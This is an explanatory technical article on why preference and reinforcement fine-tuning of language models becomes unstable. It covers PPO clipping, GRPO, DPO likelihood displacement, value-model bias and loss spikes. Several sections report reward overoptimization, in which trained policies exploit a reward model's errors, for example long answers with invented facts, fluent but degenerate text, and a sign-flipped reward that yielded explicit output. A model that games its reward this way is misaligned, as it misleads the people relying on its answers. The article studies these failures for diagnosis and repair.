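# Training instability in preference and reinforcement fine-tuning of language models: causes, remedies and lasting effects

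## How models are fine-tuned on preferences and rewards, and the signs that training is failing

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers adjust the model until its answers suit people or pass a test. In some runs, the loss jumps, the updates become enormous, or the model's output degrades into noise. Engineers call these failures training instability.

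The computing time that a failed run can waste has grown quickly, because reinforcement learning (training on scores that the model's own answers receive) has become a much larger share of the work. DeepSeek's R1, of January 2025, used about 5% as many processor-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. For Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model of October 2026, reinforcement learning used more than 1.7 times as many processor-hours as pretraining and took four weeks on some 10,500 processors. Both comparisons come from a lecture by Lambert (2026), *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, which describes reinforcement learning at the frontier as "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem". Instability also delays smaller projects. The final reinforcement learning runs for the open model Olmo 3 Think 32B took about five days, at least one of which was lost to stability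 issues, according to the team's report, which Lambert (2025) quotes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Policy, reward and reference model

The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. One round of reinforcement learning samples responses (called rollouts) from the policy, scores them, and changes $\theta$ to make high-scoring responses more likely.

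The scores have two common sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they come from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to give each answer a number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the assumed chance that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under that formula. The resulting scores estimate human preferences and are reliable only on text similar to what people compared.

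The other source of reward is a program. For a mathematics problem, this program, called a checker, compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checker doesn't drift as the policy changes, though it can still have bugs or loopholes.

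A policy that chases reward alone may wander into strange text that happens to score well. To discourage this, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for departing from it:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and sampled responses, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. If the policy makes a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers that response's reward by 0.23. According to Rafailov and colleagues,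 the penalty is there to keep the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety in the output.

### PPO and its lopsided clip

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert writes the basic update rule, the policy gradient, as the direction in parameter space that makes a token more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the outcome was. That number is usually the advantage $A$, which measures how much better or worse the response was than expected. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled tokens and a negative one lowers it.

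Sampling long responses is slow, so engineers prefer to take several updates from one batch of rollouts. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. The importance ratio corrects for this. For token $y_t$ it is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

with the current policy on top and the policy that sampled the token underneath. Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the tokens that came before. Multiplying the advantage by this ratio reweights old samples as if the current policy had drawn them. Without a brake the method is dangerous. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that repeated steps on the same data often produce "destructively large policy updates", and proposed the objective that gives PPO its name. In the notation of language models, training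 maximizes

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \min\left( \rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t \right) \right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of that range. The original paper suggests $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A further network, the value model, predicts how much reward is still to come at each token, and $A_t$ is the difference between what the response earned and what the value model predicted.

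Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current policy gives it 0.30. The ratio is 1.5, which is above the upper limit of 1.2.

If the advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant with no slope, so this token contributes nothing to the update. The token was good, but the policy already gives it a much higher probability than before, so PPO does not push that probability higher.

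If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, the unclipped term, so the token keeps its full gradient, at 1.5 times the ordinary weight. The table also includes the two cases in which the token has become half as likely, where the relevant limit is the lower one, 0.8.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Contribution to the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
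| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers the token's probability, weight 1.5 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises the token's probability, weight 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

PPO ignores a token only when the policy has already moved its probability far enough in the desired direction. This is sensible, because a bad token that has become *more* likely still needs correcting. However, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a token with a positive advantage can carry a weight of at most $1+\varepsilon$, while the weight of a token with a negative advantage can grow without limit. If such a token's probability really has risen from 0.01 to 0.30, a weight of 30 is at least defensible. But if the 0.01 is an error, for instance because the sampling engine and the training engine computed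 different probabilities from the same model weights (training-inference mismatch), that error can let one token dominate the whole update.

Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further, but it leaves the ratio and the KL divergence free to grow. Readers tend to miss this distinction, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) draws explicitly. Because all tokens share the same parameters, updates on other tokens can keep changing the probability of a token whose own gradient is zero.

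Clipping improved performance by a wide margin in its original tests. Schulman and colleagues trained networks on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, and 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. But these were robot-control networks with only two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the result is weak evidence of how clipping behaves over thousands of tokens in a large language model.

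### GRPO and DPO

PPO's value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant that does without it, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The policy answers the same prompt $G$ times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

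Every token in answer $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The rest of the objective is PPO's clipped expression, averaged over the group, and the KL penalty is usually subtracted from it directly.

If a model gives eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore biases training towards prompts where success or failure is rare. Lambert treats this as a trade-off, because a lone success on a hard problem may be exactly what the model should learn from.

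Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops sampling and the separate reward model altogether. Rafailov and colleagues started from the KL-penalized objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form: the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that relation around expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that extra term cancels, which leaves a loss that a developer can minimize directly on stored pairs:

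$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\big( s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) \big) \right], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta \big( \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$$

The score $s_\theta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. The preferred answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\beta$ again controls how close the policy stays to the reference model. Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$, lowers that of $y_l$, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The same team found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO avoids stale rollouts and importance ratios, but its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so the probability of the preferred answer can also fall, a problem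 called likelihood displacement.

### Four ways to fail

Describing the failures takes two more measurements. Entropy gauges how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, which falls to 0.17 if one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared components. It indicates how large a change the current batch would make to the model's weights.

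A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss, which may or may not subside. A gradient explosion is a sudden rise in the gradient norm. Most training code limits the norm by shrinking the gradient when it is too large. This is called gradient clipping and is different from PPO's clip. It doesn't change the gradient's direction, so the update can still be harmful. An entropy blow-up is a runaway rise in entropy that ends with the policy picking tokens almost at random. Entropy can also fall to nearly zero, in which case the policy gives the same answer every time and training has no different answers to compare.

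Collapse, the failure that ends runs, is a fall in reward or output quality that ordinary further training does not reverse. Few papers define it numerically, but YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) do in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*. They date a collapse to step $t$ if the reward drops below half its value at $t$ within the next 50 updates and stays below that level for at least 10 updates in a row. The rule is usable for reading a graph, but it also covers runs that dip for a dozen steps and then recover by themselves.

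These failures tend to occur together. In the four pairings of model and dataset that YSS and colleagues plotted, using two models of about 4 billion parameters, entropy rose sharply as the reward fell. They had picked settings that were prone to collapse, so the pattern alone doesn't show that rising entropy causes the collapse. Better evidence comes from their intervention, in which they estimated whether each token's update would raise or lower entropy and discarded the updates that would raise it most. All four runs then stayed stable for the length of the experiment. When they also discarded the updates that would lower entropy most, all four collapsed sooner than with no filter, one Gemma model at about step 250 instead of 500. Training on fewer updates would not by itself produce that difference, so entropy growth looks like part of the mechanism, at least in models of this size.

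### Why the loss is a poor alarm

In most of machine learning a falling loss is a sign of progress, but in reinforcement learning it can mislead. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its introductory course on policy gradients, warns that "the loss function means nothing" in this setting. An ordinary loss measures performance on fixed data, whereas a policy-gradient "loss" is designed so that its slope, at the current parameters and on fresh data, points towards higher reward. Its value measures nothing of interest, and driving it down on one batch usually wrecks the policy.

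GRPO shows this clearly. The advantages in a group sum to zero by construction. When the trainer takes one update per batch, every importance ratio equals 1, so the reward part of the loss is zero whatever the policy is doing, and only the KL penalty remains. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user of TRL, a widely used training library, reported a loss stuck at zero. Someone replied that multiplying the logged KL of 0.00055 by the default $\beta$ of 0.04 gives 0.000022, almost exactly the reported loss. The gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12, and the model was training normally.

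A policy loss of zero can also occur in a run that has stopped learning. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained in five successive stages, the last of which crashed early. From step 21 to step 70, the policy loss was exactly 0. The KL term fell from 0.74 to 0.055, lower than at the end of any earlier stage, because the penalty was pulling the broken policy back towards its reference. Final entropy was 1.27, within the range of the four earlier stages. Policy loss, KL and entropy therefore all looked fine, but the gradient norm had dropped from about 0.15 to 0.003, and the policy was learning nothing from its task.

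Engineers watch several quantities at once, because each can miss some failures. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system, found that final reward on the training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out ones. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book of failed runs on small budgets, mentions a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Response length is easy to log, and *DAPO* links it closely to stability, though answers don't always lengthen steadily in healthy runs. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists length, reward and KL among the logged metrics, along with the spread of rewards within each group, which shows whether GRPO has a training signal. When one engine generates samples and another trains the model, the gap between the probabilities they compute is often the earliest warning, according to *Probing RLVR training instability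 through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026).

A cruder check, separate from the training metrics, is the model's score on knowledge-heavy exams such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Fine-tuning rarely changes these scores, so Lambert takes a drop of 10 to 20 points as a sign that something in the set-up is badly broken.

### Loss spikes in pretraining

Pretraining also has a long record of instability, but there the loss *is* a fair warning sign, because it measures prediction error on text that the model did not write. Chowdhery and colleagues, who trained Google's PaLM model, tested whether bad batches of text caused spikes in the loss. They replayed the same batches from other checkpoints and the spikes did not recur, so the data alone could not be the cause.

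*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, October 2026) took this further by separating what triggers a spike from what makes a model prone to spikes. The trigger can be as small as a single token. In one spike, the model had to complete the word "Commandery", and its loss on that token was 610. Replacing the preceding token with a comma lowered the loss to 12.7. Skipping the batches that triggered spikes and restoring an earlier optimizer state only delayed the next spike. In five matched pairs of runs, adding learnable scale factors to the network's normalization layers (which keep internal values in a steady range) largely removed these brief spikes.

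A slower kind of failure remained, in which a run looked healthy for most of training and then deteriorated permanently. Its timing depended on numerical precision. Among models of 28 million parameters, those that kept the output layer entirely in a 16-bit format failed first, those that mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic failed later, and those that computed the layer in 32 bits stayed stable. Chen and colleagues produced these failures in small models at unusually high learning rates, and they concede that the results may not fully carry over to large models.

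Reinforcement learning makes the same separation harder. The policy generates its own training batches, so restarting from an earlier checkpoint produces different data, and replaying the stored rollouts would train one policy on another's text. Damage can also compound, because a slightly worse policy generates slightly worse responses for the next update to train on.

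## PPO runs that collapsed under a learned reward model or a faulty value model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI used PPO to make GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, continue passages of fiction in a positive tone. Labelers picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from about 5,000 such choices, and PPO maximized that model's score minus a KL penalty. People preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time, but one run went badly wrong.

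### The sign-flip bug

While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, because reversing the whole training signal also turns the penalty for leaving the reference model into a bonus for leaving it. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well. On the most natural reading, the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, so that only the reward was upside down:

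$$-\left( r + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \right) = -r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The policy kept producing fluent English while it was optimized toward the continuations that people would rate worst. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only such text, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and didn't discover the problem until training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler halt a run, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop an assembly line.

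Without a KL penalty, a policy rewarded only for positive sentiment wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Anyone who reads a sample can spot that failure. The model trained with a sign-flipped reward was harder to catch with automatic checks, because its text was fluent and the optimizer was correctly maximizing the wrong reward.

### Pattern collapse and PPO-max

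A reward can also mislead PPO when the code is correct. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) trained a Chinese chat model with 7 billion parameters on 28,000 prompts that tested whether it was helpful and harmless. Under plain PPO the loss converged and the reward rose, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found that higher rewards meant better answers. The policy had settled into a few kinds of answer that the reward model overrated, which the paper calls pattern collapse.

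The reward model's mistakes explain how the reward could keep rising. Where its scores differed most from Chinese annotators' judgments, it had given the higher score to a much longer answer that contained invented facts. In English, it gave lower scores to answers that admitted to lacking information. When the prompt asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, it scored a reply that confidently called the dish a porridge above one that requested more details. PPO amplifies errors like these, and more of them appear as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

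Other measurements did reveal the problem. The KL divergence from the starting model changed sharply and the answers grew longer. Perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) fell, which means that the model assigned higher probability to its own text. The distribution of rewards across prompts kept its shape while training was stable and developed a long tail after the collapse. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the best version of the model probably comes before the collapse, while the reward is still rising.

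They then tested many published tricks and combined the useful ones into a recipe called PPO-max.

| Component | What it does | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward normalization and clipping | Subtracts the running mean, divides by the running standard deviation and cuts off extremes | Steadied training for a time, though the warning signs kept growing |
| KL penalty on each token | Charges the policy for departing from the starting model | Critical for long runs |
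| Value-model pretraining | Trains the value model before the policy starts to change | Gave more stable optimization |
| Global gradient clipping | Shrinks oversized gradients | No clear difference between settings |
| Small experience buffer | Keeps the stored rollouts recent | Even very old rollouts caused only late fluctuations |
| Pretraining loss | Mixes ordinary next-token prediction into the updates | Reduced the damage to scores on a Chinese knowledge exam |
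| Value-loss clipping | Limits the updates to the value model | Conflicted with changes to the advantages when used together |

The KL penalty seems to have contributed most to stability. Earlier researchers at Anthropic had given it a weight of 0.001 and noticed little effect, but a weight of 0.05 kept long runs stable. A bonus for high entropy could also stabilize runs, but changing its cut-off by only 10% made them fail. Changing PPO's clip range made little difference, as one would expect if instability depends on the total distance the policy moves, which the clip doesn't limit.

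PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On harmful English prompts, human judges preferred the resulting model's answers in 62% of comparisons and the starting model's in 5%. The evidence for each component is weaker because Zheng and colleagues mostly compared training curves from shortened runs, so it is hard to say how much any one component improved the final model. They also warn that stable training does not guarantee better results.

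### When training is smooth and the reward is wrong

Pattern collapse is largely a case of reward overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this as a regime in which raising the proxy reward (the score that training maximizes) strictly lowers the true reward. Overoptimization can happen even when the optimizer is stable.

To measure it cheaply, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model. The gold model labeled the data, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and the experimenters optimized against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for reinforcement learning:

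$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted and depend on the reward model's size and training data; this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient from earlier. True reward peaks where the slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it peaks at a KL of about 7.4 and returns to its starting level at about 55.

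The strongest evidence that overoptimization is a separate problem from training instability is that the 2022 experiments also found it in best-of-$n$ sampling. This method draws $n$ answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. It never updates the policy, so gradients cannot explode and the policy cannot collapse.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts, training models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Two of the 1-billion runs drifted to KL values of about 50 and 85. They received higher rewards, even after the KL penalty, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The 1-billion reward model was already unreliable, agreeing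 with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is below chance, while the two larger reward models agreed on 73% and 77%.

Comparing the training reward with an independent judgment of quality usually shows which of the two problems a run has. If the reward rises while the independent score falls, the reward is probably at fault, and sensible remedies are to stop training earlier, strengthen the KL penalty or improve the reward model. If a trustworthy reward falls, the fault is probably in the training process. The two problems can be hard to tell apart, because a policy that has drifted far enough to produce extreme rewards may also produce extreme updates.

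### Implementation details that affect stability

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 choices that papers often leave out, several of which affect whether PPO trains at all. One is whether to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same weights give a token a different probability on each pass. If a token gets 0.20 on one pass and 0.25 on the next, the ratio is 1.25, which exceeds the clipping limit before the policy has been updated. The KL estimate becomes unreliable for the same reason. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off.

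The end-of-text token also causes trouble, because many programs use it as padding to make the sequences in a batch equally long. The trainer ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end of each summary, and the model may never learn to stop. Failing to stop matters more in reinforcement learning, because the reward model has learned to score a response only at its end-of-text token. A summary without one has no meaningful score, so the team gave it a fixed reward of −1.

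PPO code also commonly rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation too made the summaries shorter, and the judge preferred them less often, although they did about as well as other summaries of the same length. With the full set of choices and one learning rate for every stage, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Huang and colleagues tested reward scaling separately, but they mostly explain their other choices without testing each one.

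Following OpenAI, they also started the value model as a copy of the reward model. Both networks read text and return a number, but the reward model's output is meaningful only at the last token. At earlier tokens it was almost always negative. For one summary it was −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 near the end and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. PPO still worked with this starting point on summaries of at most 53 tokens. A year later, researchers at ByteDance blamed the same choice for a training collapse with much longer responses.

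### Why PPO failed on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The model already reasoned at length before answering, and a checker returned 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school competition, began to fall as soon as training started, and the responses became much shorter.

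This was not overoptimization of a learned reward. The checker ignored the reasoning and looked only at the answer, so it had no evident preference for short responses. The team looked instead at how PPO assigns credit to individual tokens, which it does with a formula called generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

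$V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction of the final reward given the text so far, and $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is zero until the end. Each $\delta$ therefore measures how much the expected reward changed when the policy added a token. The advantage sums these changes over the rest of the $T$-token response, and $\lambda$, conventionally 0.95, gives less weight to later ones.

A value model copied from a reward model gives low scores to unfinished text, and its predictions tend to rise simply because the response is more complete. Most of the $\delta$ terms are then positive whether or not the tokens were good. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token, a token with 100 more to come gets a false advantage of about 0.20, and one with 10 to come gets 0.08. Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages against position and found that earlier tokens had larger ones. They infer that this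 bias led the policy to favor early tokens and finish sooner, so it stopped reasoning at length.

Ordinary training did little to correct the value model, because its targets used the same $\lambda$. The reward arrives at the last token, and its weight is multiplied by 0.95 for each token further back. Only 0.6% of it is left after 100 tokens, and reasoning can be thousands of tokens long. For tokens early in a long response, the value model therefore learned almost entirely from its own mistaken predictions.

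One of the team's two changes was value pretraining. They froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the value model to predict the rewards those responses received before letting the policy change. The shortening disappeared, which is good evidence that the value model had caused it. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The team suspected that longer pretraining led to overfitting.

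Their other change, decoupled advantage estimation, used a different $\lambda$ for each network. The value model's targets used $\lambda = 1$, so the final reward reached every token undiminished. The policy's advantages kept a lower $\lambda$, because at $\lambda = 1$ each advantage depends on the entire rest of the response and is very noisy. Accuracy was 29.4% with a policy $\lambda$ of 1, but 41.9% with 0.99 and 41.3% with 0.95.

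In runs limited to about 8,000 tokens, these changes raised AIME accuracy from 5.6% to 41.9%. GRPO, which needs no value model, reached 35.8% under the same limit. The paper's headline claim of a rise from 5.6% to 49.0% overstates the gain, because the 49.0% comes from runs with twice that limit.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, added five more changes to the method and then removed the changes one at a time, a test the earlier work lacked.

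| Version | Yuan and colleagues, AIME (%) | *VAPO*, AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without value pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Full method without decoupled estimation | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |

Without value pretraining, the model collapsed in the same way as under plain PPO, so the badly initialized value model is the best-supported cause. The evidence for reward decay is less direct. In the earlier paper, the run without decoupled estimation matches the run with $\lambda = 1$ for both networks on three of four reported measures, so the two runs probably used the same set-up. If so, the reward didn't decay at all, and the lower score would reflect noisy policy updates. *VAPO*, however, attributes its own 27-point drop to decaying rewards.

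*VAPO* also adjusted the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of each response, with $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Without this adjustment, the score was 45%. The full method peaked at 60–61% in each of three runs, and none of its runs crashed.

### How far the diagnosis extends

Some PPO runs on reasoning tasks were stable without these repairs. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports smooth training with plain PPO and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. According to *VAPO*, that project estimated advantages from the full final reward. This amounts to $\lambda = 1$ and avoids the decay, so the project's success fits the ByteDance account fairly well. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the opposite, with stable training for $\lambda$ below 1 and unstable training at $\lambda = 1$. But its unstable run used just four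 problems, and the reward stayed at −0.5 throughout, so it is weak evidence about training on a large set of problems that the model can sometimes solve.

The results of the earlier chat experiments also seem to conflict with this. Zheng and colleagues found that starting the value model from the reward model or from the chat model led to similar results. Their chat responses were presumably much shorter, so the bias would have had less room to build up. They did find that pretraining the value model helped, and the practice is still used. *T1* (2026), a project on agents that work in a computer terminal, trained a value model together with a policy for one pass over a dataset, then kept only the value model and used it to start the main run.

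A better starting point for the value model does not solve every problem. *SPPO* (2026) examined ten randomly chosen problems and found that the value model typically could not tell correct responses from incorrect ones until the last few tokens. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) estimated the true values at points within a response by sampling many continuations from each point. These values could change sharply between points while the value model's predictions stayed nearly flat. One reason the paper gives is that neighboring training examples differ by a single token and so carry much the same information.

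*EasyPPO* (2026) compared its method with plain PPO, VAPO and one other variant on coding, mathematics and search, and found that the older methods often collapsed late in training. It attributes part of the problem to responses cut off at the length limit, which add noise to the rewards. Leaving those responses out of the value model's training can backfire, because it changes what the model learns. *EasyPPO* instead used smaller batches for the value model so that gradient clipping could limit the effect of outliers. With this and two other changes, its runs stayed stable for 200 to 300 updates. Many engineers abandoned the value model because of instability, which *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) likewise attributes to how they updated the model rather than to the network itself. It trained the value model in advance and then froze it. This made training stable, but the experiments covered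 only mathematics with 4-billion-parameter models.

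## Direct preference optimization: preferred answers that become less likely

DPO has no value model to initialize badly and no separate reward model, so it avoids the main causes of the PPO failures. However, training can reduce the probability of the answers people preferred by a factor of 100 or more, even while the loss falls as expected.

### A loss that depends only on the gap

For one pair of answers, let $u$ be the difference between the two scores in the DPO loss, $s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)$. Regrouping its terms gives

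$$u = \beta\Big[\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big) - \big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The first inner bracket is the current gap between the two log-probabilities, and the second is the reference model's gap, which never changes. The loss for the pair, $-\log\sigma(u)$, has the slope $-\sigma(-u)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

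The upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected one therefore have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$. This weight starts at $\beta/2$, when $u = 0$, and shrinks as $u$ increases.

Suppose the preferred answer starts with a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one with −12, and training moves them to −15 and −40, so the gap grows from 2 to 25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.10, but the preferred answer is now only $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer had risen to −5 and the rejected one had fallen to −30.

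The reference model does little to stop both answers from becoming less likely, because it enters the loss only as a constant offset to the gap between their log-probabilities. Since the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, the probability these two lose must go to answers outside the pair.

### Why both answers fall together

The equal and opposite pushes might be expected to raise one answer and lower the other. They often don't, because both answers depend on the same parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

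$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times the weight above. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If it is small, the preferred answer rises and the rejected one falls. If it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, both fall, and if it exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$, both rise. The gap widens in every case.

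For example, let $g_w$ have length 1 and $g_l$ length 2, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. Their inner product is 1.6, so the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 0.6 (in units of $C$) and that of the rejected answer falls by 2.4. With a cosine of 0.3, the log-probability of the preferred answer would rise by 0.4.

Yuan and colleagues trained models on the same dataset of Reddit summaries and found that the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers tended to rise together in Mistral 7B and fall together in Llama-3 8B. A joint rise can also do harm if the rejected answers are unsafe. The rejected answer often had the larger gradient, which favors a joint fall. In their simplified models, the inner product of the two answers' gradients grew as the answers shared more tokens.

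In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain the decline by differentiating the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves. They find that as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the derivative with respect to that probability goes to infinity, while the derivative with respect to the preferred answer's probability goes to zero. *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that DPO can produce extremely large gradients that make both answers less likely.

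The algebra is right, but these derivatives are with respect to the answers' probabilities, while training updates the model's parameters. Converting them means multiplying by $\partial\pi/\partial\theta = \pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi$. The factor $\pi$ cancels the blow-up and leaves the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$, which never exceeds $\beta$ and is the same for both answers. A very unlikely rejected answer therefore doesn't make the gradient explode by itself. A milder version of the claim still holds, because the log-probability of an unexpected answer has a larger gradient than that of an answer the model already expects. This may be why the rejected answer so often dominates.

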